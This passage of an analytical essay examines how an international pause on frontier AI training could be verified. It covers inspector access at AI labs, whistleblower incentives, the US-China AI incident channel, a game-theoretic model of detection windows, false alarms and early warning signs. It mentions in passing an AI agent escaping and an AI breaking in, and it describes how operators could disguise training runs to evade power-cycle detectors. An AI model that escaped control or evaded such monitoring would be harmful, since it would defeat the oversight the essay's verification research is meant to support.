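The rules on talking to staff matter even more for detecting a restart. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors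 can ask to meet other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would be a poor rule for a treaty inspector, because an employee's unconfirmed warning could be the first sign of a secret training run.

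Time is another constraint. When METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, they had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine isn't a neutral source, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged this problem with the investigation in their own report.

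Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release comes too late to catch dangers that appear during development. Such a test would also come too late to stop a banned run, because it could only show that someone had already trained the model. Inspectors monitoring a halt would need to see every cluster's schedule, the training code and the records of new chips, and to speak privately with any employee. Governments would also have to choose and pay the inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

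### What staff know

The people who plan a cluster's work know things a chip count can't show, such as whether the company is keeping it free next month to train a model, who approved the training and whether managers told them to describe it as something else. They may also know about experiments too small to detect by satellite or power meter. Researchers usually keep notes and results, so a person who comes forward can often tell inspectors where to look.

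Staff tips could also help inspectors decide which warnings to take seriously. In the earlier example, a site with one warning sign had only about a 4% chance of preparing a secret restart. Suppose staff give a credible tip at one in five sites preparing a secret restart, and at one in a thousand innocent sites. A site with both the warning sign and a tip would then have about an 89% chance of preparing a restart. But inspectors could learn very little from the lack of a tip, since four out of five sites preparing a restart wouldn't produce one.

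Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and large rewards, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $1 billion fine on an AI company would earn an informant $100–300 million. But a foreign government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the reward would have to come from a separate fund. Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone who couldn't safely stay in their own country.

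Existing whistleblower protections may not cover the staff who would notice a restart. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it mainly covers warnings about catastrophic danger or breaches of the law itself. An engineer who set up the training cluster might not qualify, and starting a large training run doesn't in itself breach SB 53.

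Interviews could draw information from people who would never volunteer it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee such interviews to prevent mistreatment. But its presence could also frighten the researcher into silence, because that government might have ordered the secret project. He favors funding research into better lie detection, but today's polygraphs aren't reliable enough to establish whether someone is telling the truth.

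### Why people might keep quiet

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 10% with 10 people, 39% with 50 and 99% with 500. If fear or careful selection cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure for 500 people falls to 39%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one arrest could deter everyone else from reporting.

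Company staff might stay quiet because they own shares, trust their managers or don't want to harm their friends. People working on a state project could face prison for speaking out, and many might believe they were protecting their country from a rival that was also cheating. Managers could also divide the work so that few people understood its purpose. An engineer can keep servers running without knowing whether they are being used to train a model.

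The Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful precedent because it broke a treaty, could pass for permitted research and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions for years, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force. Violations of an AI halt would have to be exposed much faster.

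Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the American government used his claims to help justify invading Iraq in 2003. Large rewards would attract more false reports as well as more true ones. Inspectors should therefore treat a tip mainly as a reason to check particular chips, files or people.

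AI could make staff a weaker safeguard over time. Scher points out that a secret project might need only compute once AI systems can do the research. A handful of people could then run a project that would once have needed hundreds. Monitoring the AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers, but inspectors could do it only if they knew which chips the systems were running on.

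### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A government that suspected the other side of cheating would need a way to ask about it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

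Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

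The leaders have discussed AI, but by early December nobody had publicly confirmed that the dialogue had met or that anyone had used the incident channel. The governments also haven't published a definition of "incident" or said who would answer a message. One observer quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a break-in by an AI. An unannounced training run might not count as an incident.

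The channel could still be useful in a halt. Each government could give notice of permitted training runs, including the site, the number of chips and the planned FLOP. A good precedent is the 1988 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Governments could also explain a sudden movement of chips, report missing ones or warn that an AI agent had escaped. An early explanation might prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

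But each government would decide what to send, so the other would need a way to check that information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Without inspections, a government that denied a secret run could offer little proof. The accuser might also struggle to present its evidence, because details from a spy or whistleblower could reveal the source.

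## How quickly must a secret restart be detected?

A government that suspects a secret restart has to find evidence, check it and act before the other side gets too far ahead. The response window is the time it has to do all three, starting when the secret training begins.

Gan estimates the window in *Agreements Have a Clock* by adding a second country to the model of restart times described earlier.

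### How long would a cheating country need to catch up?

In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it stop capability research at the same time. The follower then secretly restarts while the leader waits. It advances partly through its own research, which speeds up as compute grows, and partly by copying what the leader already knows:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

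The gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the share of it that copying closes each month, about 10.6%. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but as the gap narrows there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would catch up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u is the initial ratio of copying to own research. Because copying fades, catching up takes longer than the six-month lead suggests. Gan chose the inputs so that the follower needs 12 months at the start of the halt, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate and not a result of the model.

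In the model, compute keeps growing during the halt, so a follower that secretly restarts later has more of it and catches up faster. It would take 8.61 months if it restarted after one year and 5.74 months if it restarted after two, even though neither country's AI had improved in the meantime. A ten-month deadline for inspectors to detect a breach would therefore be short enough if the follower restarted on the first day of the halt, but if it restarted a year later, it would overtake the leader about six weeks before the deadline.

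The window shrinks only because compute grows, so a halt that also froze the number of chips would mostly keep it from shrinking. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that limits compute more than algorithms, partly because that version would be easier to enforce.

Gan's follower restarts its whole research programme, whereas a real cheat would probably use only the chips it could hide. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a project with a tenth of the follower's compute would do its own research at 32% of the follower's speed. With inputs that give 12 months for the full programme, the constant-speed formula gives about 20 months for this smaller project, and 28 months for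 one with a hundredth of the compute. The window grows little because most of the project's progress comes from copying. In practice, a project also needs compute to use what it copies, so a small one would probably be slower.

The window could also be much shorter if the halt is meant to prevent small runs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors are very unlikely to confirm a three-day run before it ends, so to enforce that cap they would have to find the hidden chips before the run starts.

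### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Suppose inspectors make m findings a month, on average, about a country that is secretly training. If the findings come at random and the response window is w months, the chance of at least one in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

Whether this chance is high enough depends on what the country could gain. Gan gives each outcome a value, which is the same for both countries:

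| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other never responds (B) | 3.2 |
| Both comply (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other gets ahead | 0.6 |

These values combine the benefits of surviving and of controlling advanced AI with the costs of development. For example, Gan assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries comply. Survival is worth 1, control is worth 4 and is split equally between the countries, and stopping subtracts 0.2. Complying is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

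A country that cheats gets B if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors do find out, the other country restarts and both get R. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if

C ≥ B × e^(−mw) + R × (1 − e^(−mw))

Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

In words, halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. If each country pays k for every unit of m, it will join only if C − km is at least R, which gives the participation condition:

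m ≤ (C − R) / k

Gan sets k at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ ξ × k / (C − R) ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the halt. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

| Month of the halt | Window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of complying after monitoring costs | Average wait for a finding if 90% of breaches are to be found in time |
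|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 5.2 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 3.7 months |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 3.1 months |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70, less than racing | 2.5 months |

The last column, calculated from the detection formula, shows how low a standard deterrence is in this model. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors find only about 32% of breaches in time, and the other 68% succeed. A one-in-three chance of ending up in a race is just enough to make a country indifferent between cheating and complying, so a leader who was overconfident, or who valued control more than Gan assumes, would cheat.

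Finding 90% of breaches in time would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the halt. Neither country would pay for that at Gan's price. The price would have to be about 70% lower at the start, and about 86% lower after two years.

### What would make the agreement last longer?

The next table shows the last month in which cooperation can work in the model when one input changes.

| Change | Last month |
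|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Responding to a finding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |

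The halt in the example lasts 36 months, so from month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. Month 31.8 is therefore not a point at which the agreement fails.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month halt by about a third. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10% risk raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so detecting a restart within 5.44 months is enough. This is a fairly large gain from a term that both sides might want anyway, though Gan presents the result as an illustration because it applies a simulated reduction to an assumed risk.

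### Closer rivals have less time

The follower in the main example gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, and its own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If copying supplied 41% and its own research made up the difference, it would catch up in 7.6 months and cooperation would work only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even without copying. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the agreement couldn't start unless monitoring became much cheaper.

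If the two countries are level, whichever one cheats is ahead immediately. Whether cooperation works then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other country can't recover. Cooperation works until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never works if the lead is six months.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up. Gan's agreement works only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months, so on that estimate monitoring would have to be about 13% cheaper for the agreement to work even on the first day.

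Secrecy about algorithms would lengthen the window for detecting a restart, since halving the rate of copying raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But it would hide safety problems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all progress if companies published their research, compared with 7% if auditors and researchers worked in near-total isolation. The wider world would get 90% of the safety-relevant information with publication and none with isolation. Three extra months seems too little to justify that much secrecy, at least if inspectors have other ways to gain time.

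### How far can we trust the model?

The exact figures in months aren't reliable. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also an assumption. Plan A's cost estimate suggests that real monitoring might be cheap compared with the stakes. A government might worry more about letting a rival's inspectors see its secrets, which the model doesn't account for.

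The most important assumption is that being overtaken is decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But the follower then has nobody to copy from and its own research is slow, so the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the follower's breach isn't decisive if finishing first is what counts. The short windows apply only if a country could do something important with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's data centres. That seems possible with very capable AI but much less likely with today's.

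The model also assumes that findings are always true, that both governments see them, and that they arrive at a steady rate. The last assumption implies that inspectors who wait long enough will find any breach, which is probably wrong. Against the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, their program detected 44% of simulated training runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. But about one run in eight gave so little sign that the program would probably never have detected it. Waiting months longer would not help detect such a run, but a different kind of evidence might.

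Even adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still do best by racing.

### Combining several signals

When sources of evidence are independent, their rates add up:

chance of a finding in time = 1 − e^(−(m₁ + m₂)w)

Suppose staff tips produce 0.02 findings a month and power meters produce 0.03. Over a 12-month window, tips alone would reveal 21% of breaches, meters alone 30%, and both together 45%. After two years of the halt, when the window is 5.74 months, together they would reveal only 25%. Inspectors would need slightly more than twice as many findings a month to get back to 45%.

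The sources may also fail together. If there is an even chance that the secret run is at an undeclared site, where there are no meters, the 45% falls to about 33%. Adding more meters at declared sites would not help detect a run at an undeclared one.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the most likely weak point. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous run falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Known smaller companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A new source of evidence about those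 chips would probably help more than a better meter at a site inspectors already visit.

### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose inspectors use Kimpson and colleagues' program at 500 declared sites and start a new test at each site every day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, they would get about 180 false alarms a year, or one every two days. If one site a year began a disguised run, and the program had an 87% chance of detecting it on the first day, an alarm would have about a 0.5% chance of being real.

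Inspectors could instead wait for alarms at the same site on two days in a row. If false alarms were purely random, this would reduce them to about one every five or six years. A real run that triggered one alarm would probably trigger another, because its power cycle would be much the same the next day. Alarms on both days would then have roughly an 83% chance of being real, but waiting for the second would add a day's delay.

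Some false alarms have causes other than chance. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of servers dedicated to reading prompts can also have a regular power cycle. If five of the 500 sites did such work, they would trigger alarms every day, and the chance that a new double alarm was real would fall to about 14%. Inspectors could visit each of the five once and add its normal cycle to a list of known causes. But an operator that learned the list could adjust its training to match a cycle on it.

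False alarms would be more dangerous in Gan's game, where a finding leads directly to a restart. If inspectors had a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each country, there would be a 38% chance of at least one false accusation in two years, so the halt could easily collapse even if no country had cheated.

Governments have to check a finding before they respond, and checking uses up the time they have to respond. In Gan's main example, each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months.

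### Which warning signs appear first?

Evidence of preparation is especially valuable because it appears before the window opens. The next table lists the main signs in order of how early they could appear. The times are rough estimates based on the methods and cases described earlier.

| Sign | When it could appear | When it wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and grid requests | One to two years before a run at a new gigawatt site, four months at the fastest | The project uses an existing site |
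| Chips missing from production records | At the next count, perhaps a year before | Someone hid the chips before counting began |
| Unusual orders for memory, cooling or networking | Months before | The project has a stockpile |
| A tip from staff | Any time after planning starts | Everyone who knows keeps quiet |
| A company recalls chips it has rented out | About three months before | The company already controls enough chips |
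| Chips moved to one site | Weeks before | The chips are already together |
| A regular power cycle | Minutes to a day after training starts | The site is undeclared or the disguise works |
| False entries in computing logs | At the next check, perhaps a month after | The site is undeclared or the run is small |
| An unexplained rise in a model's abilities | Months after | The developer keeps the model secret |

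Baker and colleagues add two methods that could work early. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could point to an undeclared site. Inspectors could also study the design of a new data centre to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants.

Early signs can make up for much of the lost time. Suppose a country begins work on a secret site two years into the halt, and inspectors start investigating it six months before training begins. They have 11.74 months to obtain a finding instead of 5.74. With the two illustrative sources above, their chance of obtaining one in time rises from 25% to 44%, almost as high as on the first day of the halt.

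A developer that already runs a large declared cluster would give few of these signs, and inspectors might have no warning before the power readings changed. If a halt leaves large clusters intact, inspectors therefore need quick checks at declared sites and can use the slower methods for everything else.

### Who judges the evidence, and what can they do?

Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a breach matters, and having a response ready. In an AI halt, inspectors could collect the information, and a joint technical body could judge whether a site had trained a model and roughly how large the run was. Each government would almost certainly decide for itself how to respond.

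That decision could take far longer than the one or two months in Gan's examples. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Russia denied it. The United States didn't leave the treaty until 2019. A government that benefits from a halt has a reason to accept a weak explanation, because acting on the evidence could end the agreement and start a race.

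Fixed deadlines would help. The parties could agree that two independent warning signs at the same site lead to an inspection within two weeks, and that refusing the inspection counts as a breach. A country that wanted to stall would then have to do so openly. Saving time matters most late in the halt. If checking and deciding took two months, then two years into the halt the two illustrative sources would have 3.74 months to produce a finding, and would do so in time for only 17% of breaches.

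The threatened response must also be one that a government would carry out. In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own training. This threat is credible if what the leader regains in the race is worth more than the added spending and danger. In the main example, the leader regains a 60% chance of surviving with half of the control, worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Restarting requires 0.6 in extra development spending and brings a loss of 0.2 from the added risk to survival. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total of 0.8, so the leader restarts.

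This depends on the race being fairly safe. Gan also tries the much higher risks from his own simulation, in which a race that begins at the start of the halt has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather be overtaken than restart, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, but cooperation then works only until month 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe in a race is only 28%, the threat is credible from the first day, but each country gains so little from the halt that it lasts only about three days. These results make it hard to say how long a real agreement would hold.

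A government could respond without racing, by demanding that the other side shut down the site under inspection, imposing sanctions, or restarting only as much training as the other side had done. Plan A would have both sides destroy their new data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests building the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks set aside in advance. A threat to do this might be more credible than a threat to race, because it would leave both sides with less compute. Destroying the data centres would not stop a secret project whose chips were somewhere else.

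It is also a drastic response to a finding that may be wrong. The same post estimates a chance of around 20% that a secret project overtakes Plan A's deal, or comes close enough to force its members to act. It cites a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty about the group's model of secret projects, so this comparison is tentative. But if it is even roughly right, governments should worry at least as much about ending a sound agreement over weak evidence as about missing a violation.
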